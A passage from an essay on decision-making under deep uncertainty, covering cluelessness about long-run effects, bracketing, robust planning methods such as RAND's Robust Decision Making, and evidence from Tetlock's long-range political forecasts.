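| 36% | 6 | 6 |
| 55% | −22.5 | 6 |
| 80% | −60 | 6 |

The nets could be worth anything from −60 to 15, so neither option ranks above the other. The donor may choose either, even though the nets do ten times as much good for the child she can identify.

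Kollin and colleagues invented the numbers, and in their example the nets can only make depletion more likely. But a much narrower range would be enough, since the nets stop being clearly better once it extends past 36%. If the future mattered a thousand times as much, the range would only need to extend 0.006 percentage points above 30%. Longtermists rely on the size of the future to make up for poor prediction, but here a bigger future makes the problem worse because it magnifies harms as well as benefits.

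The nets and the wish aren't tied, because a small extra benefit to either would break a tie. If the nets were worth 15 units to the child instead of 10, their range would be −55 to 20, which still includes the wish's 6. Greaves makes a similar contrast with Buridan's ass, which starves because it can't choose between two equally good options. Unlike the ass, which could have picked either option without worrying, a clueless donor has reason to feel uneasy whichever she picks.

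Mogensen doubts that projects aimed at the far future escape the problem, since nobody has good evidence that they achieve their ultimate aims. Greaves and MacAskill reply that no reasonable set of probabilities would include one on which AI safety spending saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues consider that overconfident. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $100 spent on AI safety saves 100 lives if we expect 10¹⁴ future people. If the set also includes a probability on which the spending raises the risk by as much as they think it lowers it, the estimates range from −100 to 100 lives, which includes the 0.025 lives that $100 spent on bednets saves. Effective altruists' experience with OpenAI is a reason to include such a probability, at least for some grants.

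Mogensen can't prove that a rational person's probabilities must be so spread out. He relies on intuition, and says he is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities anyway. He also admits that the maximality rule has drawbacks. Suppose one bet pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and another does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But the rule lets someone whose probability of rain ranges from 10% to 90% refuse each bet in turn and miss the guaranteed $5. He finds faults in rival rules too. One of them judges every act by its lowest expected value, which would require the donor to choose the wish.

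### Attempts to repair the rule

The Effective Altruism Forum's August 2026 competition for critiques of cluelessness drew 76 essays. Thornley won (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). One of his objections is that the maximality rule permits options that aren't best on any probability. Suppose one plan is worth 10 if war comes and nothing otherwise, a second is worth 10 if war doesn't come and nothing otherwise, and a third is worth 4 either way. If the chance of war could be anything, neither of the first two plans beats the third on every probability, so the rule permits the third. But tossing a fair coin to choose between the first two has an expected value of 5 whatever the chance of war, so even someone with no idea how likely war is can rule out the third plan.

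Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, liked the argument but thought it offered little positive guidance. A plan that is best under one probability in the set may look terrible under another.

Magnus Vinding, a joint runner-up, objects in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* that the maximality rule depends too much on outliers. In the donation example, the nets rank first if the range ends at 35.9% but not if it ends at 36.1%, and nobody can draw the boundary that finely. Vinding would let preferences come in degrees. One of his measures divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The nets have a midpoint of −22.5 and a half-width of 37.5, while the wish has a value of exactly 6. On this measure, the wish beats the nets by 28.5/37.5, or 0.76.

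That measure gives an answer, but the answer also depends on where the range ends. If the upper limit were 40% instead of 80%, the nets would be worth between 0 and 15, with a midpoint of 7.5, and the measure would favour them. Clifton likewise doubted that people could set the limits well enough to use the measure. The judges said the winning essays hadn't significantly changed their minds, though all three judges had already written in defence of cluelessness.

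### Outcomes nobody has thought of

So far the donor has known which outcomes to worry about. Engineers who adopted chlorofluorocarbons for refrigerators around 1930 valued them because they didn't burn or poison people. The possibility of damage to the ozone layer hadn't occurred to these engineers, so they couldn't even misjudge its probability. Philosophers call this unawareness, and it can concern an outcome, as it did here, or some of a person's options, as it did for Thorstad's donor.

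DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that ordinary expected value doesn't suit people who want to count every effect of their actions, because they can't conceive of many of the futures that matter. He proposes a version that explicitly accounts for what they have missed, and concludes that they still can't tell which strategy is better using it.

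In a simple model, the known effects favour an action by *K* units, and there is a probability *c* that something unforeseen will add anywhere from −*M* to *M*. The action's expected advantage then lies between *K* − *cM* and *K* + *cM*, so it is clearly better only if *K* is greater than *cM*. If the known advantage is 9 lives, the chance of a surprise is 10%, and the surprise could take or save up to 1,000 lives, the range is −91 to 109 lives.

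The unknown effects would cancel in expectation if people had no information about them, but they have some. Inventors look harder for benefits than for side effects, which suggests that the surprises will mostly be bad. But people also tend to notice the possible harm of an action more readily than the harm of doing nothing, which suggests the opposite. Nobody knows how strong these biases are, so unawareness still results in complex cluelessness.

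People can learn from past surprises when they plan over shorter horizons. A regulator can look up how often new chemicals turned out to be dangerous and allow for that when judging the next one. Nobody has a similar record of how actions turned out after a thousand years, so DiGiovanni's argument is much stronger against longtermism than against ordinary planning.

### Going with a best guess

Greaves considers the reply that people should settle on whatever probabilities seem right to them and choose the act with the highest expected value. Mogensen calls this the "Naïve Response". Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, is more sympathetic to it. He suggests that a clueless person can have a precise but fragile probability, one that further thought or evidence could easily change.

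A best guess always produces a decision. The donor might spread her belief evenly between 30% and 80%, which gives an average of 55%, and choose the wish. But if she thought the nets were as likely to slow depletion as to hasten it, her average might be 30%, and she would choose the nets. She can reach either conclusion without learning anything about malaria, population or resources. *Should you go with your best guess?* argues that indeterminate beliefs are a rational alternative, but concedes that accepting them doesn't by itself imply large changes in which causes to support.

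In a 2026 summary of his argument, DiGiovanni says that we are justified in preferring one act to another only if, roughly, we have grounds for expecting that an ideal reasoner in our place would prefer it. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, a reply on the same forum, objects that he moves too quickly from "this question is hard" to "nobody can form a reasonable judgement about it, however carefully they investigate". The first claim is obviously true of the far future, but the second is very strong and should need a strong argument.

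The objection is a good one against anyone who treats cluelessness as permanent, but Mogensen claims only that the evidence we have now doesn't settle the ranking. To answer him, a defender of best guesses has to show that her guess contains some information. She could do that over a few years by comparing her forecasts with what happened, but nobody can make that comparison over millennia.

### Benefits too large to ignore

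In "The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism" (2006), Cowen argues that some near-term benefits are large enough to pursue despite our ignorance of the long run. Greaves says Cowen relies on unforeseeable effects largely cancelling out, at least when the act is big.

How reliably we can judge an act by its foreseeable benefits depends on how many later effects it has. Suppose it has a million, each equally likely to save or cost one life. Their total will typically be within about 1,000 lives of zero. An act that saves one life immediately would then have only a 50.04% chance of being better overall than doing nothing, while one that saves 3,000 would have a 99.9% chance. With a trillion later effects, the typical total rises to about a million lives, and the chance for the act that saves 3,000 falls to 50.1%. If the future is long enough, no foreseeable benefit is big enough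 to make people confident that an act will be better overall.

Cowen doesn't need that confidence if the later effects are symmetrical. They then add nothing to the expected value, so saving 3,000 lives is still better than saving one. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a forum essay with the same title as Lenman's paper, makes this point about ordinary expected-value judgements. It adds that even if we couldn't tell which acts have the best consequences, the consequences might still be what matters.

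The size of a benefit helps less with complex cluelessness. Saving a million children from malaria does a million times as much direct good as saving one, but it also has a much larger effect on population, and nobody knows whether that effect is good. If the uncertain effects grow in proportion to the benefit, the big act is as hard to judge as the small one. Cowen's argument therefore works better against Lenman than against Greaves.

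### Survival and knowledge

Specialists in deep uncertainty look for plans that do well enough in many futures. Some longtermists look instead for goals that would be good in nearly all of them, such as human survival, or knowledge that later generations could use.

Pursuing such a goal makes sense only if reaching it would be good and the proposed action makes reaching it more likely. Survival is good only if future lives will on the whole be worth living, including those of any animals or digital minds that people create. Tarsney argues that the good and the bad are unlikely to balance exactly. That is a strong reply to someone who believes they do, but not to someone whose range of expected values runs from very bad to very good.

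A person who can't tell whether it is good for our descendants to exist can hardly be sure that it is good to make them more capable by giving them more knowledge. If she is confident that they will use knowledge well, research looks more promising, because they can apply its findings to problems nobody has thought of yet.

Kollin and colleagues concentrate on the second test. They accept for the sake of argument that extinction would be bad, but point out that efforts to prevent it might backfire, using examples from the philosopher Simon Friederich. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. Research on new pathogens, meant to prevent pandemics, could help someone build a biological weapon. Even publicising a danger could give people the idea of using it to do harm.

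These examples show that harm is possible, but not that it is about as likely as benefit. Some projects also have fewer ways to go wrong. Cataloguing the orbits of large asteroids, for example, gives little help to anyone who wants to cause harm. Someone who is confident that survival is good has decent grounds for thinking that this work helps, but much weaker grounds for thinking that a campaign to change nuclear strategy does.

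### Setting aside what we are clueless about

Kollin and colleagues propose bracketing, which means basing decisions on the effects we aren't clueless about and leaving out the rest. In the simpler version, bottom-up bracketing, the donor considers each beneficiary separately. The nets are better for the child with malaria, the wish is better for the other child, and she can't tell which is better for future generations. She leaves future generations out, and the remaining effects favor the nets by 10 to 1.

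Bottom-up bracketing can go badly wrong, however. Suppose you know nothing about the bias of a coin and have two options:

- Option A gives Ann 1 unit, and also gives 10 to Ben if the coin lands heads or to Cara if it lands tails.
- Option B gives Ann nothing, but gives 20 to Cara if the coin lands heads or to Ben if it lands tails.

You can't say which option is better for Ben or for Cara, so you set them aside and choose A for Ann's sake. But B produces 20 units however the coin lands, and A produces only 11.

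Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer top-down bracketing, which looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom the comparison is clear. B is clearly better for Ann, Ben and Cara together, so this method favors B. In the donation case, the largest such group is the two children, so it still favors the nets. An anonymous writer defended the bottom-up version in another prize-winning essay from the 2026 competition, arguing that reasons to help come from individual people and not from totals.

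Both versions can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Someone who naively followed such a ranking might make a series of trades and end up with something worse than she started with. Kollin and colleagues extend their theory to sequences of choices in a way that avoids this, though they aren't confident that their extension is the best one.

The results also depend on whether we treat the beneficiaries as people, moments in people's lives, or regions of space and time. DiGiovanni, who helped develop bracketing, doubts that its most plausible versions will give much guidance. Buying nets seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and if we count people individually, we can't ignore them merely because they live later.

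### Near-term and long-term aims

Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours near-term aims. We usually know more about what will help people alive now than about what will help people in the year 5000, so we will usually set aside people in the far future. Bracketing doesn't imply that they matter less, and they would count again if somebody found an action that clearly helped them.

It also doesn't automatically favour bednets over work on AI. A commenter on *Bracketing cluelessness*, a forum post about the paper, pointed out that many longtermists expect AI to endanger the people who receive the nets. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety spending is 0.008 lives saved per $100, about a third of what the nets save. But that estimate is based on a 0.1% chance of catastrophe this century. If the chance is 1% and the spending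 prevents the same share of catastrophes, it saves 0.08 lives per $100, about three times as many as the nets.

This argument for AI safety works without assuming a vast future population, but only if there is evidence that the spending makes people alive today safer. If a donor can't tell whether a grant would reduce or increase the danger to these people, she can't count their survival as a reason to make it.

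## The case for plans that do well enough in many futures

A donor who can't tell whether bednets help or harm the far future still has to decide what to do with her money. Governments face a similar problem when they build flood walls or power stations that will outlast any forecast they trust. Since around 2000, researchers at RAND have argued that planners should test their plans against as many futures as a computer can generate, instead of trying to find out what will happen. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert 2019) describes the best known of their methods as a way to use computers to make better decisions rather than better predictions.

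### How Robust Decision Making works

Lempert, Popper and Bankes designed the method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) for choices that depend on what may happen 30 or more years ahead. Any single forecast that far ahead is almost certain to be wrong, but a varied set of forecasts may contain something close to the truth. In 1893, the American Press Association asked 74 commentators what life would be like in the 1990s. One expected most businesses to communicate electrically, and another thought three hours would be a long day's work. Nobody in 1893 could have known which of them to believe, but a planner could have checked whether her plan would work if either forecast came true.

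The method has six steps:

1. Build a computer model of the system the plan is meant to influence.
2. List the plans to compare.
3. Generate hundreds to millions of futures by varying everything in the model that is uncertain.
4. Calculate each plan's regret in every future, meaning its shortfall from the plan that does best in that future.
5. Search for the conditions under which each plan does badly.
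6. Improve the plans or invent new ones, and repeat.

For plan *j* in future *f*, where *j*′ stands for every plan on the list in turn, the regret is

Regret(*j*, *f*) = max over *j*′ of Performance(*j*′, *f*) − Performance(*j*, *f*)

A robust plan has small regret across a wide range of futures and under the different values of the people who have to agree on it. Planners can also divide the regret by the best plan's performance, since falling $100 short matters more when the best plan earns $200 than when it earns $1 million.

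Planners who follow Lempert and colleagues mostly need their model to produce a variety of futures, whereas engineers who use a model to predict how an aircraft will fly need it to be accurate. These planners would rather include a few impossible futures than miss one that could ruin the plan, because they can examine a strange future later and discard it, but they learn nothing from a future the model never produced.

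Planners can still use probabilities near the end. Once the search has shown that a plan fails only under one or two conditions, a planner can ask how likely those conditions would have to be for her to choose a different plan. She may be able to answer that even if she can't say exactly how likely they are.

### Carbon taxes and subsidies

*Carrots and sticks for new technology* (Robalino and Lempert, 2000), an early application of this approach, examined whether governments should subsidise low-emission energy as well as tax carbon. Standard economics favours the tax alone, because a technology that firms won't buy even under the right tax isn't worth its cost. But early buyers may help later ones by bringing prices down and showing how well the technology works, and they have no reason to count that benefit when deciding whether to buy.

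In the model, many firms choose among high-emission energy such as coal, medium-emission energy such as gas, and low-emission energy such as renewables. The firms differ in how they weigh cost against performance and in how much risk they will accept, and they learn about new technologies by asking other firms. The model has more than 40 inputs, many of them poorly known. Robalino and Lempert varied these within plausible ranges and used a program to search for combinations that roughly matched the energy market and emissions of 1995. They also required that no technology grow from 1% to 50% of the market in less than 20 years, which would be faster than energy technologies have spread in the past. The program found 1,611 combinations. In the resulting futures, yearly carbon emissions during the 21st century ranged from about 1 billion tons to more than 30 billion.

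They compared three policies:

- a tax that starts at $100 per ton of carbon and rises by 5% a year, but drops back to $100 if the world economy shrinks
- a subsidy of 40% of the cost of low-emission technology, which ends for good once that technology has half the market, or if it has less than a fifth after 15 years
- the tax and the subsidy together.

They used the 1,611 futures to find the four inputs that most affected how low-emission technology spread, and added the damage done by climate change as a fifth. They then compared the policies on a grid of values for these five inputs, instead of running every policy through every future, and measured regret as lost world output between 1995 and 2045.

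The tax alone did best where firms were similar, had little to learn from one another, and couldn't expect prices to fall much as sales grew. Elsewhere the combined policy usually did better. Differences between firms mattered because they produced a few keen early buyers. The subsidy persuaded these firms to buy, and the others then learned from them. The subsidy alone was never a good response. Robalino and Lempert calculated that a government should prefer the combined policy if it sees only about a one-in-three chance that these benefits of early adoption are important. They then searched about 5,000 other points for exceptions. The tax alone did best at a few, such as those where firms learned nothing from one another, and at some others the results varied too much to tell which policy was better.

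Two officials who disagree about the future of solar power can both accept this result if each thinks the chance is above one in three. This is an advantage over a forecast, because neither has to persuade the other.

However, all the futures came from a single model. When Robalino and Lempert assumed in earlier work that climate damage depends on each year's emissions instead of on the carbon dioxide built up in the air, the combined policy did less well. They also say their description of how firms learn from each other is almost certainly poor. Varying the inputs protects a plan against wrong numbers but not against mistakes in the equations all the futures share. Lempert and colleagues recommend varying the equations too, though they admit this is harder to automate.

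### Plans that change course

The subsidy has two trigger points, which are observable conditions, set in advance, at which a plan changes course. A government can adopt the subsidy without knowing whether the technology will succeed, because the subsidy ends either way.

Lempert and colleagues reached a similar result for the much larger problem of how to combine economic growth with environmental protection over the 21st century. No fixed plan did well across the futures they modeled. The plan that did best set environmental targets ten years ahead and adjusted policy every year to meet them, unless the cost rose too high. They then asked RAND experts to imagine surprises, added these to the model, and tested the plan again.

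Flood defences show why such plans appeal to engineers. Thorstad's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* describes how the Thames Estuary 2100 project had to decide how high to build London's river wall so that it would last until 2100. The city could flood if the wall is too low, and taxpayers' money is wasted if it is too high. Climate models do not reliably predict the level of one river so far ahead.

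Planners who use adaptive pathways replace this single choice with a sequence. They work out under what conditions each measure will stop being enough and what they could do next. Suppose a wall can cope with a rise of 60 cm, raising it takes 15 years, and scientists are confident that the water won't rise faster than 2 cm a year. The water could rise 30 cm during the work, so the builders should start once it has risen the first 30 cm. That will take 15 years at 2 cm a year and 60 years at half a centimetre a year, but nobody has to know today which it will be.

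The planners need a reliable upper limit on the speed of the rise, and there may not be one for AI. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord warns that AI systems able to improve their successors might make five years of progress in one. Society could then miss the smaller accidents that would otherwise have prompted regulation. A trigger point is useless if the damage comes before anyone has time to respond.

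Somebody also has to keep measuring and pay for the work when it is needed. A government can put an agency in charge of this for a few decades, but it can't ensure that one will still be doing it in the year 5000. Lempert and colleagues aim more modestly to leave later generations with good options and let them decide. That aim fits flood walls and energy policy better than it fits longtermism, though a longtermist could reply that preventing extinction also keeps later people's options open.

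### Three rules and one table

Even after finding out where plans fail, a planner still has to choose one. Suppose a minister can pay for one of three programmes to prepare her country for advanced AI. The long programme builds institutions and trains experts over 15 years. The emergency programme produces crude safeguards within a year. The mixed programme does some of both. Her advisers score how well each would work if technological progress is slower than expected, as expected, or faster.

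| Programme | Slow | Expected | Fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 100 | 90 | 0 | 45 |
| Mixed | 65 | 60 | 35 | 35 |
| Emergency | 45 | 45 | 45 | 55 |

Regret is zero for the long programme unless progress is fast, in which case it falls 45 short of the emergency programme. Regret for the other two programmes is largest if progress is slow.

Three common rules each pick a different programme:

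- **Expected value.** If the chances of slow, expected and fast progress are 30%, 50% and 20%, the programmes are worth 75, 56.5 and 45, and the minister should choose the long one.
- **Minimax regret.** This rule picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which is the mixed programme.
- **Robust satisficing.** If a score of 40 is good enough, only the emergency programme passes in all three futures.

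Each answer depends on something the minister may find hard to defend. If she lowers the pass mark to 35, the mixed programme passes in every future too, and if she raises it to 50, the emergency programme passes in none. The programme with the highest expected value stays the same across a wide range of probabilities. If the relative odds of slow and expected progress stay fixed, the long programme leads until the chance of fast progress reaches about 48%, the mixed programme leads from there to about 63%, and the emergency programme leads above that. So if the minister is sure the chance is well below 48%, she can choose by expected value without a better estimate.

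Minimax regret ignores probabilities, so a disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance counts as much as a likely one. Lempert and colleagues also cite other faults that the statistician L. J. Savage listed when he studied the rule. When a group uses it, a view held by one member counts as much as a view held by all the others, and members can get their way by exaggerating. Lempert and colleagues therefore look for plans with small regret over many futures and report where a plan does badly, instead of judging it only by its worst future.

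Info-gap theory, developed by Yakov Ben-Haim, is another way to choose without probabilities. A planner starts with her best estimate and asks how far wrong it could be before the plan stops being good enough. If she estimates that a river will rise 50 cm, a wall that holds back 80 cm can tolerate an error of 30 cm, and a more expensive wall that holds back 110 cm can tolerate an error of 60 cm. Ben-Haim and two colleagues, whom Mogensen and Thorstad quote, recommend choosing the satisfactory plan that tolerates the most error. The method depends on the starting estimate, because a plan that tolerates large errors around 50 cm may still fail if the river rises 150 cm. Ben-Haim also offers a version for people such as entrepreneurs, who would take a big risk for the chance of a big gain.

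### Whether probabilities come back in

Robust plans are supposed to do well in a "wide range" of futures, and Mogensen and Thorstad ask how anyone can measure that range without probabilities.

Suppose the minister's pass mark is 50, and a proposed crash programme scores 95 if progress is fast and 0 otherwise. The long programme passes in two futures out of three and the crash programme in one. But an adviser could split fast progress into three futures, depending on whether an American company, a Chinese company or a government leads. The crash programme would then pass in three futures out of five and the long programme in two, so the ranking would reverse even though nobody had learned anything about AI.

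Counting futures treats each as equally likely, so it has the same problem as the principle of indifference. Three operations researchers who proposed a robustness rule in 1972 admitted that it gives the same answers as assuming equal probabilities and scoring acceptable outcomes 1 and all others 0. Generating more futures doesn't solve this problem. Robalino and Lempert used 1,611, but a search program determined how many were of each kind, so the share in which something happens is not the chance that it will happen.

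Mogensen and Thorstad answer by counting probability distributions instead of futures. A planner with poor evidence may have a whole set of distributions, and she can ask how much of the set gives a plan a good enough expected value. Savage objected to this too. If she is equally confident that the chance of a flood is 10% and that it is 30%, he argued, she should call it 20%, which leaves her with a single probability. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that this follows only if one member of the set is correct and she doesn't know which. Many philosophers who defend imprecise credences think the right response to poor evidence is the whole set, not any single member. On that view, measuring the set doesn't mean assigning probabilities to its members.

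Measuring the set gives an answer in some cases where the maximality rule gives none. In Mogensen's example of the bednets and the wish, the chance that resources run out if the donor buys nets ranges from 30% to 80%. The wish is always worth 6 units, and the nets are worth at least zero only if that chance is 40% or less. If zero is good enough, the wish is good enough across the whole range and the nets across only a fifth of it, so she should grant the wish. But she has to assume that each percentage point counts equally, and it is hard to see what could justify that except believing that each is equally likely.

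Mogensen and Thorstad have their own doubts. Planners usually say that the probabilities are unknown, which suggests that correct probabilities exist. Most planners also count futures rather than probability distributions. Because exactly one future will happen, Mogensen and Thorstad find it harder to answer the charge that counting futures implicitly assigns them probabilities.

The objection weakens the rule for choosing a plan more than it weakens the search for weaknesses. An analyst doesn't need to count futures to report that a subsidy adds little when firms have nothing to learn from one another. A plan that passes in every future on the list also passes however the analyst divides them. Counting becomes necessary only when every plan fails in at least one future, which is usually the case.

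### Why good enough and not best

Someone who wants a robust plan doesn't have to satisfice, or settle for a plan that is good enough. In 1966, Martin Starr proposed choosing the plan that is best under the largest share of possible probability distributions. Mogensen and Thorstad ask why planners should prefer satisficing to a rule like Starr's.

They answer by treating each distribution as a voter. Starr's rule is like an ordinary election in which everyone votes for one candidate. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a carbon tax with a subsidy and 40% prefer a tax alone, so the combined policy wins. If someone then offers two versions of it, with a larger and a smaller subsidy, its supporters may split 30% to 30%, and the tax alone wins. Planners can divide any policy into as many versions as they like, so a rule vulnerable to vote-splitting can give almost arbitrary results. Robust satisficing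 is like approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Most supporters of one combined policy would also approve of the other, so the split does no harm.

This defence works only if the standard for "good enough" doesn't depend on which plans are on the list, and regret does depend on that. If the minister's advisers add the crash programme to her table, the best score under fast progress rises from 45 to 95. The mixed programme's largest regret rises from 35 to 60, while the emergency programme's stays at 55. Minimax regret now favours the emergency programme because of a plan that nobody would choose. Adding a plan can also change which plans meet a regret-based pass mark, so Mogensen and Thorstad recommend a fixed one.

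Lempert and colleagues chose to judge plans by regret partly because decision-makers want plans that won't look foolish later beside the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad give this reason much less weight. They also argue that, for disasters, a plan should be judged by whether it keeps people above some minimum. If the Earth became too hot for life and nothing could have prevented it, every plan would have zero regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

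But a fixed pass mark can rule out a plan that does much better in most futures. If the mark is 40, a plan that scores 41 in every future beats one that scores 39 in a single future and 100 in all the rest. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that satisficing could be only a first test, with other considerations deciding among the plans that pass. That prevents a planner from picking the worse of two acceptable plans, but the plan that scored 39 is still rejected. They also concede that approval voting may be worse than voting methods that need no pass mark, and consider this the strongest obstacle to their defence.

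### Whether the method works

Mogensen and Thorstad point out that nobody can know yet whether people who use robust planning end up better off, because the methods are recent and the plans concern the distant future. The studies they mention cover how decision-makers use these tools and what they think of them, not long-run results. Plenty of evidence shows that traditional methods fail under deep uncertainty, but it doesn't show that robust planning does better than other replacements.

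Thorstad has since defended Robust Decision Making as a heuristic (a procedure that deliberately leaves out some information) designed for institutions rather than individuals. An agency can spend months on modelling that would be absurd for one person choosing a job. It also has to deliberate as a group and explain its decisions to the public, and a list of the conditions under which each plan fails helps with both.

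These are good reasons to expect public agencies to find the method useful, but they are weaker evidence of whether its recommendations turn out well. For a flood wall, that evidence will build up over the coming decades as the water rises and engineers compare their choices with the alternatives.

### Ord's warning about regret

In an interview that Wiblin published in August 2026, Ord says that people thinking about AI timelines often make the mistake of choosing the plan that minimises regret over the one that maximises impact. By regret he means the feeling of having wasted years on something, not the shortfall that planners calculate. His example, in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, is writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to pay off. He would feel terrible if transformative AI arrived while the publisher was typesetting it. But he puts the chance of transformative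 AI arriving within five years at about 20%, so the book loses only about a fifth of its expected value. If it would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quicker project, it still does about eight times as much.

In the interview, Ord also discusses a reply from Greenblatt, who gives a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years. The book would still do five times as much good on that estimate. But Greenblatt has other reasons for favouring quick projects. Fewer people are working on the possibility that AI comes soon, and that possibility is more dangerous and easier to plan for concretely. Ord accepts that these reasons apply to many people. He guesses that about half of the plans that would pay off in the 2030s should be replaced by faster ones.

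His warning also counts against minimax regret as planners define it. The minister who chooses the mixed programme reduces her largest regret from 45 to 35 but gives up 18.5 units of expected value, a quarter of what the long programme offers. That trade is worth making only if she has some reason to care about regret itself.

This counts less against robust satisficing when failure would be a disaster. Ord loses a few years if his book comes too late, but a country with no safeguards might lose far more. If the long programme scored −100 instead of 0 under fast progress, its expected value would fall from 75 to 55, and the mixed programme would have the higher expected value. Much of the disagreement between the rules disappears once the scores reflect how bad the worst outcomes are. The remaining disagreement matters most when nobody can give even a rough probability.

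In Ord's example, the mayor of a town beside a volcano needs both an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts within a year and earthworks to divert the lava in case it erupts later. Wiblin summarises Ord's advice on AI as a portfolio of work that would hold up whether AGI arrives next year or after 2040. Each person can specialise in one period when AGI might arrive, as long as somebody covers the others. Individuals can then choose their work by its expected value while the group stays robust to different arrival dates.

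Ord also considers how one of his proposals could backfire, much as a RAND analyst might do with a computer. The proposal is a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It might provoke a backlash, let developers stockpile computing power, or leave many of them just below the limit and ready to race when it ended. To address the stockpiling, he suggests extending the restrictions to the few companies that make essential chipmaking equipment.

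Turning this into a full analysis would require a model that produces plausible futures for AI. Robalino and Lempert could reject futures that didn't fit the energy market of 1995 or in which technologies spread faster than they ever had. A modeller of superintelligence has no past examples to check against, so she would have to keep a much wider range of futures, and the answer would depend more on which plans and dangers she had thought to include.

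## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Tetlock's research on political experts is less damning than its reputation suggests, and some of the forecasts he collected, which can now be checked, were more accurate than most people expected. Sceptics often cite this research to argue that the minister choosing among programmes for advanced AI shouldn't trust her advisers' forecasts. If she did trust them, she could pick the programme with the highest expected value.

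### Down to chance, or only towards it

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living to put probabilities on future events. Each question had a fixed set of answers, such as a country's borders staying the same, expanding or contracting, so he could compare the experts' forecasts with those of a "dart-throwing chimp" that picks answers at random.

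Experts were barely more accurate in their own field than outsiders were, and they had trouble beating simple rules that extrapolate from base rates. Journalists and politicians took this to mean that experts do no better than chance. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, reject that reading. They say that accuracy fell as the time horizon grew, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the topic, and that the book had no data on whether forecasting more than five years ahead is futile.

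People also cite the book for the claim that accuracy declines towards chance five years out. This is easy to misread as saying that five-year forecasts are no better than chance. Suppose a forecaster's Brier score on yes-or-no questions, where lower is better, is 0.12 at one year and 0.15 at five. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, so at five years she keeps about three-quarters of her one-year advantage over that strategy. Muehlhauser looked up the book's scores and found a smaller gap than he had expected between short-term forecasts (one or two years) and long-term ones (mostly three to five years).

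Tetlock later said there is no evidence that anyone can forecast politics ten years ahead, a remark Masrani quotes against longtermists. Tetlock was describing a lack of data more than a test that forecasters had failed.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to come due

Tetlock also asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 some longer-range questions. These were a sideline because few people expected to find any skill at 25 years, and the last outcomes weren't known until 2022. One set was about whether each of about twenty countries or groups would openly declare that it had nuclear weapons and test one. The other set, which he used only in 1997, had 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Forecasters gave probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years in steps of 0.1, and spent about a minute on each country. Some were experts on the topic, and the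 rest were well-educated specialists in other fields.

Tetlock and colleagues report these Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Topic and horizon | Share of cases that changed | Always saying "no change" | Always giving the base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
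| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base-rate column is a hard standard, since nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known how often change would happen.

All the scores (lower is better) got worse with time, partly because change became more common, which made the questions harder. Comparing the forecasters with the base rate allows for that. At 25 years, the nuclear experts' score was half that of the base rate, so they still knew a great deal. The border forecasters' scores were about a third lower than the base rate at five and ten years but only about an eighth lower at 25, so most of what they knew had stopped being useful by then.

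A second measure gives similar results. It compares a country that went nuclear with one that didn't, and counts how often forecasters gave the first a higher probability of doing so. Guessing would succeed half the time. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a follow-up to their study, Tetlock and colleagues report that the nuclear experts succeeded 98% of the time at five years and 97% at 25. Non-experts fell from 93% to 89%. On borders, both groups fell from 86% to 75%.

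The experts' average 25-year forecast was above 70% for each of India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three countries that declared and tested weapons. Non-experts gave them just over 50%. Experts gave Taiwan 1% and Japan 5%. Their largest error was on Iran, which they gave 52%.

The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that long-range forecasting works where causes are regular. To build a bomb, a state needs particular materials, skills and motives, and an expert can check for them. But borders change for many reasons that differ from place to place, so someone who understands Sudan may know nothing useful about Kosovo. If Treisman is right, accuracy falls at different rates for different topics, and researchers have to find the horizon at which forecasts become useless separately for each one.

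The evidence for this is thin, however. Every nuclear success involves one of three countries, two of which appear in both years' questions, and only 15 of the forecasters were nuclear experts. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a reasonable chance, and admit that they asked easy questions in a placid period of history. They checked whether the experts' lead came from countries that anyone could have ruled out. The lead remained when they counted only the three countries that went nuclear, and when they added Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. So the study is good evidence against the claim that people can foresee only the obvious 25 years ahead, but it can't show how many topics are like nuclear weapons and how many are like borders.

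The track record is even less help with rare disasters, which matter most to many longtermists. In 1997, nuclear experts gave an average chance of 5% that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and non-experts gave 13%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better, but they would have scored worse if somebody had. Even if the risk were 5% a year, there would be a 28% chance (0.95²⁵) of 25 years without a nuclear attack, so the lack of an attack doesn't show which group had the better estimate.

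### Old predictions about technology

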